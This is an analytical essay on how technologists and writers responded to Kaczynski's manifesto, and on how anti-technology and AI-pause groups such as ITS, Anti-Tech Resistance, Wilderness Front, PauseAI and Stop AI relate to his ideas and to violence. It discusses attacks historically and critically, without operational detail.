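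The benefit Kurzweil values most is expanding the human mind, which he calls a spiritual quest. When the imagined reader asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for this, he answers, "Yeah, basically". The answer is candid, but it is open to the same objection as Kaczynski's revolutionaries, who would also risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Kurzweil can reply that nobody can prevent the risk, because he thinks the advance of technology is inexorable and people can only influence its direction.

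Kurzweil worried less than Kaczynski about people becoming superfluous. He notes that the United States had 12 million jobs in 1870, enough for about a third of the population, and 126 million in 1998, which he gives as enough for two thirds. There were about 275 million Americans in 1998, so the actual share was about 46 percent, and his figure must leave out children or use some other base. Even 46 percent is a large rise, and it came while machines were taking over most farm work. Kurzweil thought automation removed jobs at the bottom of the "skill ladder" and added better ones at the top. He saw that this would stop helping people once the new jobs were beyond anyone's ability, and concluded that people would have to merge with their machines to keep up, though Kaczynski did not expect merging to save them for long.

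### Joy turns the page

In the autumn of 1998 Kurzweil gave part of the unpublished book to Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, that the passage on machines troubled him more than anything else in it. The book named Kaczynski as the passage's author only on the next page.

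One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane". But he did not think that calling Kaczynski a Luddite was enough to dismiss the argument, and he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Joy began handing the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they discovered who had written the quoted passage. This was quite a good informal blind test, because readers who don't know that a murderer wrote something can't reject it for that reason. But it covered only three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs, and those did not include the attack on leftists or the case for destroying industry.

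Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was at peace with this prospect, whereas Kaczynski worried about just this kind of gradual adjustment.

The roboticist Hans Moravec alarmed Joy further. Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. He thought governments could tax the robots' output to support people in style, though, perhaps for a long while. His book came out long before 2016, when Kaczynski published his own argument that competition would eliminate people.

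Joy's main fear was nearly the opposite of Kaczynski's. Kaczynski thought technology took power away from individuals and gave it to large organizations, while Joy thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would give some individuals far too much. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. A bomb explodes only once, but a small group with the right knowledge might make something that copied itself and spread.

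Both fears could be justified, since a person may have no say over the power grid and still be able to start an epidemic. But protecting people from epidemics would probably mean giving large organizations more power to watch them.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Countries would verify each other's compliance, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. He acknowledged that his remedy would reduce privacy and freedom of action, and he expected people to strongly resist those losses.

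Joy based his hope on the American decision to give up biological weapons and on the 1972 treaty that banned them. That treaty is a poor example because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons, which he also mentions, is a better model. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. But Joy knew his task would be harder, because many companies want to sell robots and new medicines, while hardly any want to sell nerve gas.

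His forecasts were also uneven. He thought "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything from molecules, would quite likely arrive within 20 years, but they did not. He was much closer on AI, which he expected to reach human level by about 2030.

Joy's remedy assumes that people can give up some technologies and keep the rest, so it can work only if §121 is wrong. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Although Kurzweil was the optimist of the two, his view of inevitability was closer to Kaczynski's than Joy's was. The ozone treaty and the long restraint on human cloning suggest that Joy was right to think people can sometimes choose which technologies to use, though neither required anyone to give up a technology as profitable as AI.

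Some of Joy's readers paid more attention to the man he quoted than to his argument. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation. The passage was still circulating in July 2001, when the technology site Slashdot printed much of §173 and introduced Kaczynski as "a murderous student of technology".

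### Kaczynski claims them as allies

Kaczynski learned of Joy's essay in prison and used it in *Forward to Technological Slavery*, which sums up his position in four claims. The first is that technological progress is leading to inevitable disaster. To show that this is "not an eccentric opinion", he cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner, who had each published a warning about catastrophe. He stresses that none of them was a radical, and that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason.

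These writers are respectable, but they support less of Kaczynski's argument than he needs. Joy thought disaster was avoidable and wrote that there was "a strong and solid basis for hope". His alarm is also not independent support for Kaczynski, because part of it came from reading him.

Kaczynski's second claim is that only the collapse of technological civilization can prevent a greater disaster. He admits that he knows of no conventionally published writer who explicitly agrees, and he attributes this to timidity. But Joy told the readers of *Wired* that the Unabomber had a point, which hardly seems timid. A simpler explanation is that Joy took the danger seriously but preferred another remedy.

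In a note in Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, the publisher writes that Kurzweil and Joy "expressed their regard" for his writing. The publisher then quotes Joy's paragraph but omits the sentence that calls the bombings murderous, and changes "this single passage" to "[Kaczynski's writing]". Joy had found some merit in three paragraphs, but the edited quotation makes him appear to praise Kaczynski's writing in general.

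### Kelly: right about the system, wrong about freedom

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired*, accepts more of Kaczynski's theory than Joy does and is far more cheerful about it. He calls all technology, taken as one connected and growing whole, the "technium", which is close to what Kaczynski called the system. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly says he quotes the manifesto at length, although this upset some people, because it often makes the case for the technium's autonomy better than he can. The passage appears in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*.

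Kelly had set out his view in *The Unabomber Was Right*, a post on his blog The Technium. He finds the argument of §173 hard to answer because autopilots already fly planes, algorithms help to run power grids, and nobody could easily switch off the internet while others wanted it on. He also agrees that choices can turn into obligations. Kaczynski's example is the car, and Kelly adds sewage treatment, vaccination and traffic lights, which were once optional and which governments now impose.

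Kelly rejects the claim that technology makes people less free. He thinks Kaczynski had great freedom within a very small range of choices, and could hoe his potatoes whenever he liked. Kelly himself can walk in the mountains in the afternoon or listen to a mathematician lecture on number theory. He argues that this wider choice is why clever young people in Laos, Cameroon and Bolivia leave huts much like Kaczynski's and move to cities. In his account, they know they are giving up family support, community and clean air, but decide the city offers more.

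This migration is good evidence that most people don't share Kaczynski's values. It is weaker evidence about freedom as he defined it, because he cared about who controls the necessities of life, while Kelly counts a person's options. Someone can have many options, such as which film to watch, without having any control over a necessity such as rent.

Kelly also reads too much into the fact that people keep adopting new technology. He treats it as further proof that they have judged the gains larger than the losses. But he has already agreed that some technologies become compulsory once enough people use them. Someone who buys a car because the local shop has closed has not decided that life is better with cars than it was without them.

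Kelly's arguments about the alternatives to civilization are stronger. He notes that opponents of civilization can always say that contented people are brainwashed, and that he might be tempted to believe them if they could describe a society he would want to live in. He is unimpressed by Kaczynski's cabin, which was dark, smoky and full of shop-bought goods, including boots, buckets and a mattress. Kelly also objects that ending civilization would kill billions of people. He once bet Kirkpatrick Sale, the historian of the Luddites, $1,000 that civilization would not collapse by 2020, and the editor who judged the bet ruled in Kelly's favor.

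None of this refutes §173. Kelly claims only that the gains have outweighed the losses "so far", and he wrote when machines decided very little that people could not have decided for themselves. He accepts that machines will make more and more of the decisions, but he does not explain why people would still have so many choices afterwards.

Kaczynski did not return the compliment. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, he ridicules both Kelly and Kurzweil for their visions of spreading through the universe.

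### Thiel and Musk

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is interested in the power process, not the machine passage. In *Zero to One* (2014), he calls the manifesto "eerily cogent" and borrows its three groups of goals, which he calls easy, hard and impossible. In the extract on Quotewise, he interprets Kaczynski as saying that modern people are depressed because all the hard problems have been solved.

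Thiel thinks this is false. According to *Summary of ‘Zero to One’, Chapter 8* (Fisher, 2019), he believes the world still has hard secrets that people can discover, so on his view destroying technology would solve a problem that people don't have. He sees Kaczynski's loss of faith in such secrets in hipsters who collect vinyl records, too.

Thiel's reply doesn't adequately answer Kaczynski, who never said that the world had run out of hard problems. Kaczynski said that scientists work on them for fulfillment, so working on even a very hard problem is usually a surrogate activity. He would have said the same of founding a company. Thiel may still be right that hard and useful work is enough for most people, because Kaczynski's test is bad at separating real goals from artificial ones.

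But Thiel's answer depends on hard problems staying within human reach, and AI has begun to solve some of the most famous ones. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a young mathematician may well think the remaining problems are either easy for a machine or impossible for anyone. That is closer to the situation Thiel described than anything was in 1995.

Elon Musk's endorsement is probably the most widely read and the hardest to interpret. On June 10, 2023, the day Kaczynski died, someone posted the manifesto's first sentence, which calls the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race. Musk replied, "He might not be wrong", according to Fortune (2023). He was then running companies that made cars, rockets and brain implants, and he announced an AI company the following month. He had also warned about AI for years, so the remark could have been sincere,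 a joke, or a bit of both. The sentence he was answering does not mention AI, and his reply does not indicate which arguments he had in mind.

### Kingsnorth and the Machine

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who had lost faith in the green movement, came much closer to accepting the whole case. In *Dark Ecology*, an essay published in Orion in the early 2010s, he writes that he is reading Kaczynski's collected works and worries that they may change his life. A third of the way through, he finds the four claims of the foreword "worryingly convincing". He struggles to think of good counterarguments even to the last, which demands a revolutionary movement, though he wonders whether this is just confirmation bias.

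Kingsnorth gives two reasons for not wanting to agree with Kaczynski. Agreeing would require him to change his life far more than he already had by giving up his television and leaving the city, and Kaczynski killed people. Kingsnorth quotes Kaczynski's account of finding a road through his favorite plateau and deciding on revenge, and says he can identify with almost every word of it, sometimes including "revenge".

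Kingsnorth's admission is unusually honest, but his two reasons explain why he would like Kaczynski to be mistaken without showing that Kaczynski is. The killings would count as an argument only against the fourth claim, mainly because a successful revolution would involve many more killings.

Kingsnorth makes a small argument of his own about the scythe. He thinks a brushcutter, a motorized tool for cutting rough grass, is heavier, noisier and more dangerous than a scythe and no faster, though he grants that a tractor is quicker on a five-acre meadow. In his view, people use brushcutters even in nature reserves because they have a religious belief in progress and assume that complicated new things must be better. If he is right, this is rather good news, because people can give up a belief far more easily than they can leave an arms race. It also doesn't fit Kaczynski's theory very well,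 since competition should weed out tools that don't work better.

Kingsnorth did not turn to violence. The Wilson Quarterly's *Dark Green* describes his alternative as withdrawing from the fray, doing physical work, caring for wild plants and animals, and insisting that nature has value beyond its usefulness. This is easier to keep up than Kaczynski's withdrawal was, because people can let a garden grow wild without living in the wilderness, but it would do nothing to stop AI.

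By the time he published *Against the Machine* (2025), Kingsnorth had become an Orthodox Christian. "The Machine" is his name for the technological culture that he thinks is destroying the earth and remaking people in its image. New Statesman (2025) quotes him as saying that the Machine makes us "lonely cogs in its drive for self-creation". He counts AI as part of it, and describes computers as a body whose mind is still developing. On his website's *What People Say* page, he reprints a line from *The Spectator* calling him a mix of Frodo Baggins and Ted Kaczynski.

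The comparison is fair as far as the diagnosis goes. But according to Charles Carman's review in The New Atlantis, *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, Kingsnorth thinks the Machine is "a tendency within us" that power and circumstance have made concrete, and also a spiritual presence. Kaczynski located the trouble in technology and competition, so he could hope that wrecking the factories would end it. If the trouble is human ambition, the survivors of a collapse would still have that ambition and would start again. Kingsnorth recommends what he calls "reactionary radicalism", a life based on tradition, prayer and loyalty to a particular place, which fits his diagnosis better than a revolution would.

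Carman complains that Kingsnorth finds the Machine nearly everywhere, from cities and capitalism to Augustine's theology, and that this makes his claims too vague to be either correct or incorrect. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants guidance about AI, because a person who suspects reason and cities as well as chatbots has no particular way to decide which AI systems are dangerous.

Other recent readers accept Kaczynski's warning but not his hostility to modern life. In an interview described in Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts that rapid innovation is risky but says Kaczynski was wrong to think people could force themselves backward. Hammond believes people still have many choices about how to design technology and which future to pursue. Feenberg made a similar argument about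 steamboat boilers, which, unlike AI, could not help design their successors.

### The charge of kinship

If Kaczynski shares some beliefs with people who want to slow or stop AI, their opponents can use him against them. A Pessimists Archive article published after his death in 2023 says that he amplifies "AI doomerism" and that taking his views on AI seriously is dangerous. It accepts that he identified some real problems, but argues that halting technology is almost never the solution. For instance, it says he was right about pollution but wrong to oppose technologies that could reduce it, such as nuclear power. It also argues that too much regulation of AI could leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a few, the outcome he feared in §174.

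That is a good objection to rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. It is weaker against a halt that applies to everyone, because then nobody would have the more powerful systems. A commenter below the article draws the same distinction, suggesting a pause on AI until safety research catches up, while work continues on fusion reactors and organ printing.

The article also argues that Kaczynski was wrong about work, since more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before. But the world's population was also at a record high, so the total is weak evidence against him. He predicted that most people would become superfluous if machines could do everything better than humans can, not before then.

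Others have made the comparison more crudely. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* reports that followers of "effective accelerationism", who want AI developed faster, regard effective altruism as "the second coming of Ted Kaczynski". Effective altruism, the movement they are quarrelling with, tries to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk.

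Sagar made a more careful version of the charge in November 2026, writing that something has gone seriously wrong if a person's worldview is "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". He also ranks the manifesto among the most widely read political texts since *The Communist Manifesto*, so he thinks the danger is real for many people.

Two people can share many premises and still be very different. In the 1850s the American abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and John Brown both believed that slavery was a monstrous crime and that ordinary politics was failing to end it. Garrison was a pacifist, while Brown led a group that dragged five men from their homes in Kansas and killed them. A slaveholder could have said that Garrison was only a premise or two away from a murderer, but that would not have made Garrison wrong about slavery.

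People who want to halt AI development usually agree with Kaczynski that competition makes it hard for any company to stop alone, and that people could lose control of their machines. But they don't share his most important premises, that reform is hopeless and that industry has to go. Someone who asks governments for a treaty on AI so that people can go on living in an industrial society rejects both.

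Sagar's warning makes more sense as advice about how easily a belief could lead to violence. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone, and who then decides that no government will act, may be held back from violence only by the belief that killing is wrong or that it wouldn't work. People who spread the belief that AI will kill everyone therefore have a reason to be clear that killing is wrong and wouldn't work.

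Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, has publicly opposed violence by individuals, partly because he expects it to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international agreement, enforced by governments through law, to stop the development of AI smarter than people. Opponents of AI also say that such violence is wrong, which matters because a reader who thinks it could work might reject an objection based only on failure.

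Yudkowsky does accept force by governments. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone broke the agreement, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Critics are right to find this alarming, because a war could kill far more people than Kaczynski did. But a public treaty, with known rules and governments that answer for enforcing it, is very different from one man choosing victims in a library. States already threaten force to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons, and people argue about whether that is wise without comparing it to Kaczynski's bombings.

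Kurzweil noticed that terrorism can distort how people judge a terrorist's ideas. Some conclude that the ideas must be as crazy as his actions. Others think a man who goes to such extremes must be partly right, and look for a more moderate version of his views. Both are mistaken, since being willing to kill for an idea is no evidence for or against it.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen gives a further reason to examine Kaczynski's ideas instead of shunning them. They are already widely known, he argues, and the worst situation is one in which people read them but nobody carefully criticizes them. He thinks philosophers might dissuade some would-be terrorists by showing exactly where such arguments go wrong. He offers no evidence that this works, but it seems more promising than telling curious readers they should be ashamed of finding a paragraph convincing.

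Moen also found some of Kaczynski's worries in two philosophers who clearly don't oppose technology. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), fears that an arms race will lead people to build powerful AI before they know how to handle it. Savulescu and his co-author Ingmar Persson, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), argue that humans evolved to live in small tribes with spears and clubs. Shortsightedness, aggression and hostility to strangers may have been useful then, but could be catastrophic in people with modern weapons. Kaczynski also thought that human nature and modern technology were badly matched, but as Moen points out, he saw the fault in the technological future, whereas Savulescu sees it in human nature.

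If sharing a few premises with Kaczynski discredited someone, it would also discredit these two defenders of human enhancement. The table compares Kaczynski with Joy, Bostrom and today's advocates of a halt, such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | Kaczynski | Joy | Bostrom | Advocates of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which technology? | All technology that depends on large organizations | Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics | Mainly advanced AI | AI smarter than people |
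| Why is it dangerous? | It takes away freedom and dignity, and may end in physical disaster | Small groups could release things that copy themselves, and robots could replace people | An arms race could produce powerful AI before people can control it | Developers don't know how to control it, so it could kill everyone |
| Can people make it safe? | No | Not in time, for the most dangerous kinds | Possibly, and the benefits could be enormous | Not with present methods |
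| Remedy | A revolution to end industrial society | Relinquishment, with verification and a scientists' code of conduct | Research on the risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation | A worldwide halt under an international agreement |
| Violence | He killed three people and defended violence as a means | He condemned it | It has no place in the remedies Moen describes | They oppose attacks by individuals, but Yudkowsky would let states use force against violators |

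## Anti-technology organizations that follow him or reject him

Several groups have built on Kaczynski's ideas since the 1990s, and newer ones oppose AI without drawing on him. Unlike a writer, who can accept part of his argument and leave the rest open, an organization has to tell its members what to work for. One simple way to distinguish these groups is to ask whether they would be satisfied if the world stopped developing AI but kept its other technology.

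### Zerzan and the green anarchists

Kaczynski's first organized sympathizers were green anarchists, who reject both the state and industry. The best known was John Zerzan, a writer in Eugene, Oregon, who met him during the court case. Zerzan belongs to the anarcho-primitivist wing, which opposes much more than industry. He traces hierarchy and war to the first farms, and looks for still earlier roots in number and language. A halt to AI would hardly satisfy him, since he also opposes agriculture.

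Kaczynski and Zerzan agreed about industry but fell out over what came before it. In *Future Primitive* (1994), Zerzan described life before farming as largely one of leisure, "sexual equality, and health". Kaczynski wrote his essay on primitive life partly in reply. He thought anarcho-primitivists were crediting hunter-gatherers with the values of the modern left, such as equality between the sexes and kindness to animals. Slade's *Does the Unabomber have any relevance to anarchism* includes a letter to a Turkish anarchist in which Kaczynski rejects the anarcho-primitivists' "mushy utopian myth".

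Kaczynski and the green anarchists also disagreed about whether to take up other causes. Many green anarchists campaign against racism, patriarchy and the mistreatment of animals because they see these as forms of the same domination. Kaczynski wanted a movement with a single aim. He feared that other causes would fill it with leftists, who would want to keep modern technology once they controlled it.

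Kaczynski had better evidence than Zerzan about working hours and violence among hunter-gatherers. But he never solved the problem that a world without industry could still have landlords and serfs. Zerzan has an answer, because opposing all domination gives him a reason to reject agriculture as well as industry. However, hunting and gathering feeds far fewer people than farming, so Zerzan's ideal world would support even fewer people than Kaczynski's.

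The journal Green Anarchy closed in 2008 after 25 issues, partly because its editors were exhausted and had begun to repeat themselves. Some anarchists went on citing Kaczynski, including a Greek anti-technology cell that quoted him in 2012. Kaczynski disavowed the anarchist label in 2019, according to Slade.

### ITS: from his disciples to enemies of humanity

The Mexican group Individualists Tending toward the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, followed Kaczynski's ideas and his example. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* describes the group's campaign against nanotechnology researchers, which included a mail bomb that injured two scientists at the Monterrey Institute of Technology in August 2011. Like Bill Joy, its members feared tiny machines that could copy themselves. Slade reports that anarchist websites spread the group's statements that year, and that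 at least one anarchist objected to the association.

ITS soon gave up on revolution. According to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, the group started close to Kaczynski, then turned to nihilism and came to deny any difference between innocent and guilty people. It also spread to Chile and Argentina. In an article about his book, *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano (2025), who studies political violence at the University of Bath, writes that such "eco-extremists" fight for revenge on behalf of nature rather than for a better future. Their targets are the "hypercivilized", people who in their view have become cogs in the technological system, which could include almost anyone with a job and a telephone.

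Lubrano (2026) reports in *War Against Technology* that ITS claimed 48 attacks before its activity seems to have ebbed. He attributes to the group the 2011 killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico and a parcel bomb sent in 2017 to Óscar Landerretche, the head of Chile's state copper company. The total may overstate what the group did, because it took credit for crimes it probably didn't commit. In 2017 it claimed the killing of a young woman, Lesvy Osorio, on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

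Kaczynski had killed people himself, so he was in a poor position to object to violence as such. He mainly criticized ITS for spreading hopelessness, because a revolution needs followers who think it can succeed and ITS was telling them that it couldn't.

He also still considered some people innocent. In 1979 he tried to blow up an airliner, but in a 1995 letter sent as FC he wrote that he was now glad the attempt had failed, because some of the passengers would have been innocent. This does little to excuse him, since he went on mailing bombs to people, but ITS's later beliefs would have given it no reason for regret.

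A halt to AI would not have satisfied ITS, and it is hard to think of anything that would. The group wanted revenge on civilization, and a government cannot negotiate over that the way it can over a demand to close a laboratory.

### Anti-Tech Resistance

Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), founded in France in 2022, kept the goal that ITS had abandoned but rejected ITS's methods. It has since renamed itself Anti-Tech Revolution, after the title of Kaczynski's 2016 book. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the group wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means.

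The group defines that system as the worldwide network of the industrial age's "authoritarian technologies", in a statement quoted in Casse-rôles' *Balance ton smartphone* (2025), a French magazine article. It wants to dismantle the network to stop the world's devastation and prevent human extinction. The word "authoritarian" recalls Lewis Mumford, who in 1964 contrasted large, centrally controlled technologies with "democratic" ones that small communities can manage. Kaczynski made much the same distinction between a water wheel and a refrigerator.

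The rest of the theory comes largely from Kaczynski. *Anti-Tech Resistance*, an encyclopedia article about the group, lists *Anti-Tech Revolution* and *Technological Slavery* among its sources. ATR has published its own argument that self-propagating systems make it impossible for people to regain control. It also argues that technology is not neutral and that reform cannot work.

ATR trains activists, holds debates and film evenings, and tries to build alliances with other organizations. Low-tech Lab's directory entry, *Anti-Tech Resistance*, lists addresses in Rennes and Paris and mentions courses in traditional and peasant skills. The group also recruits abroad, and a Polish member wrote about its 2025 summer camp. A French critic of industry had coffee with the man ATR sent to Lille and describes him as a friendly, long-haired science teacher who lived in his truck and wanted to stop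 the spread of AI.

AI has been one of ATR's main targets. In November 2024 it blocked a conference on AI during European Cyber Week, a security and defense event in Rennes, and said it had forced the organizers to cancel the session. In its press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024), ATR complained that the French state planned to spend €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030 without consulting the public. It also objected to Microsoft's investment of more than €4 billion in new data centers in France, which it said would create very few jobs and use enormous amounts of energy at a time when the government was asking citizens to save electricity.

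ATR also said that digital technology already produced 3 to 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and that two chip makers near Grenoble polluted 29,000 cubic meters of water a day. It warned that terrorists might get hold of powerful AI and that the state might use it against protesters.

Most of these complaints are arguments for regulating AI, and hardly any requires an end to industry. A government could make data centers pay for clean power, force chip makers to treat their water and ban the use of AI against crowds. ATR also objected that American companies own a growing share of the undersea cables that carry the world's data. That objection conflicts with its opposition to industry, since a group that wants no such cables has little reason to care who owns them.

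The press release may therefore attract people who want much less than ATR does. Some critics say the group's refusal to identify with the left or the right also disguises its real aims. ATR replies that it has to concentrate on the technological system. It states its goal openly elsewhere, but someone who joins to stop a local data center may not realize that ATR also opposes hospital scanners.

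ATR has been at least as hard on moderate critics of AI as on people who support it. In February 2025, when governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, ATR held a counter-summit. It also disrupted a separate counter-summit organized by the philosopher Éric Sadin, because he had invited the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom ATR accused of favoring AI. She canceled her talk. That April, ATR interrupted ChangeNow, an environmental summit, for offering what it considered false solutions. Yet in September it joined "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything"), a broad French protest movement. This alliance was looser than one might expect, given Kaczynski's warnings about other causes.

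Blocking a conference is arguably legal at best, but it is far less extreme than a bombing. The harder problem is that ATR's methods don't suit its goal. According to the encyclopedia article, its strategy is meant to end in a cascading failure of industrial technology. Lawful protest can delay a data center, but it can't easily cause a collapse that most voters would fight to prevent.

ATR calls itself an "above-ground" movement and has published an introduction to "firewalls", radical environmentalists' term for a strict separation between people who campaign in public and any who break the law in secret. A firewall can protect peaceful members from the consequences of other people's crimes, but it does not show whether those members would welcome the crimes.

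### The quarrel with the French left

In December 2025 several left-wing groups in Lille, joined by the environmental movements Soulèvements de la Terre and Extinction Rebellion, published an attack on ATR, calling it a fascist tendency within ecology. They accused it of ignoring class, racism, feminism and disabled people. They also rejected its account of technology, arguing that complex machines are a problem because they are run for profit, and that people should take them over, plan their use democratically and use automation to shorten the working day.

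Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Lille : l'« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques* defends ATR and quotes the attack at length. It appeared on the website of an anti-industrial collective that the Lille groups had also accused of bigotry, so it is hardly neutral. But it fairly points out that in 1973 the French Communist leader Georges Marchais was already accusing environmentalists of distracting workers. It also calls Kaczynski's killings stupid and repugnant, and says they were much less explosive than his manifesto.

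The accusation of fascism looks weak if it rests only on ATR's indifference to other causes, because campaigning on one subject doesn't mean opposing others. The complaint about disabled people is stronger, because people who need electric wheelchairs or ventilators would lose more than most from the end of industry. It is reasonable to ask a movement that wants this what would happen to them.

### Wilderness Front

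Wilderness Front, an American group, is closer to a publicity campaign for Kaczynski's ideas. It describes its purpose as "paving the way for a revolution to end the global technological system" and invites volunteers who can write, do research, design graphics or edit video. It adds, "We do not advocate, condone, or support illegal action of any kind." These statements appear on AntiTechRevolt, a Telegram channel that reposts the group's material.

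It credits Kaczynski with predicting that people would surrender their freedom to AI for practical reasons, and says everyone will eventually have to choose between comfort and freedom. This simplifies §173, where people drift into dependence without facing such a choice. "Comfort" also understates what they would give up, which would include insulin and much of the food supply.

Critics call Wilderness Front hypocritical for posting on Instagram. The group replies that revolutionaries have always used the institutions they wanted to abolish, and that a movement whose only long-term goal is to end technological society should use whatever works, including technology. This position is consistent, because Wilderness Front promised only to work for a world without computers, not to live without them in the meantime.

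Its promise to obey the law is harder to interpret. Spreading ideas is legal, and Kaczynski thought a movement had to do a great deal of that before any crisis came. But a revolution that shuts down a country's power stations would be illegal in any country, so a group that obeys the law can prepare for one but not carry it out. The promise therefore covers what members do now, but not what they would support later. It also would not reduce the number of people who would die if the revolution succeeded.

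ATR and Wilderness Front would probably welcome a halt to AI, since it would remove a powerful part of the system, but they would still want to shut down the chip factories, the power grid and the "green" energy projects that Wilderness Front regards as a disguise for destroying nature.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI began with a much narrower demand, for an international pause on the most powerful AI systems. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Around the same time Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started organizing the online group that became PauseAI. It has had chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*. Its volunteers raise money, help new local groups and teach citizens how to lobby politicians. It tells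 people who join its protests to stay peaceful and within the law.

PauseAI's leaders sometimes sound like ATR. Its head of strategy, Matilda da Rui, told Shaastra that AI is becoming "an extremely centralised form of power" and that technology is not neutral by default. But the reason she gives is that people with money and power develop it. If that is the problem, other people can demand a say, as Winner and Feenberg argued. ATR thinks large-scale technology is harmful whoever controls it, so in its view a vote on how to use it would not help.

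Stop AI, a smaller group based in the San Francisco area, demands a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people. Its reasons include mass unemployment and extinction. It uses non-violent civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 it expelled a co-founder, whom it accused of assaulting another member and renouncing non-violence, and told the police that it feared for the safety of AI developers. Members of the group were the first to notice the danger and raise the alarm, which shows that a peaceful group can act against a member who may turn violent.

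Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI bases its case on Kaczynski. They appeal mostly to warnings from AI researchers, many of whom are enthusiastic about technology. A properly enforced treaty would satisfy PauseAI, and a permanent ban would satisfy Stop AI. Both groups could achieve their goals in a society that kept trains, electricity and antibiotics.

### Who counts as an extremist?

A group's demands show how much it wants to abolish, but not whether it is dangerous. Wilderness Front wants to end industry but forbids its members to break the law, while a person who opposes only AI might still attack an engineer. Researchers and governments disagree about whether the extent of a group's aims or the danger it poses should matter more.

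Lubrano distinguishes anti-technology extremists from other opponents of technology by their support for violence. In his account, extremists see technology as a single "megamachine", expect an apocalypse, and think violence is justified to bring the machine down. ATR and Wilderness Front share the first belief and perhaps the second, but he argues that treating movements that use legal or non-violent methods as terrorists would be counterproductive, because it would confirm their picture of a society based on surveillance and control. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) adds that much of the opposition to data centers has been peaceful and concerns their harm to society and the environment. The Lowy Institute likewise describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern, not extremism.

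Others fear that the label is already spreading. ZNetwork's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* reports that US officials have circulated internal bulletins about "anti-tech violent extremist activity" that list "environmental extremists" among the possible threats to data centers. It argues that such a category lets officials ignore complaints about water or electricity because of who is making them. Daniel Boguslaw, a journalist who has read unpublished reports from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, goes further. He says in an interview with Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, that the security agencies need new kinds of terrorism to justify themselves. The bulletins are good evidence that the category exists, but showing that it is harming peaceful critics would require cases in which police watched or charged people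 who had done nothing violent.

Other researchers see anti-technology violence as a continuum. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article for the extremism research network GNET, Jordyn Abrams describes a "sliding scale" from people who want to destroy all industry to people who attack particular targets because of AI. Abrams accepts that many grievances are legitimate but thinks anti-technology posts on social media can lead some readers toward violence. One piece of evidence is a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults.

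Shared language is another link. GNET (2025) examined a 76-page issue of *325*, an anarchist magazine that calls technology a "mega-machine", and found similar ideas in statements claiming responsibility for attacks on infrastructure. Some insurrectionary anarchists also join public protests to make them more radical, Lubrano explains in a GNET article. In 2025 anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities while much larger crowds protested peacefully against Elon Musk. AntiTechRevolt, the channel that reposts Wilderness Front's promise to obey the law, also forwarded news of an attack on Sam Altman's home, and several readers reacted to the post with hearts.

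This evidence shows that violent and peaceful opponents of technology sometimes read the same things and attend the same events, but not that peaceful criticism usually leads to violence. The correlation in the survey could arise because some people are frightened or angry about many things. It is also much easier to tell a pollster that violence may be justified than to commit it. The term "megamachine" comes from Mumford, so a search for people who use it would also find many historians.

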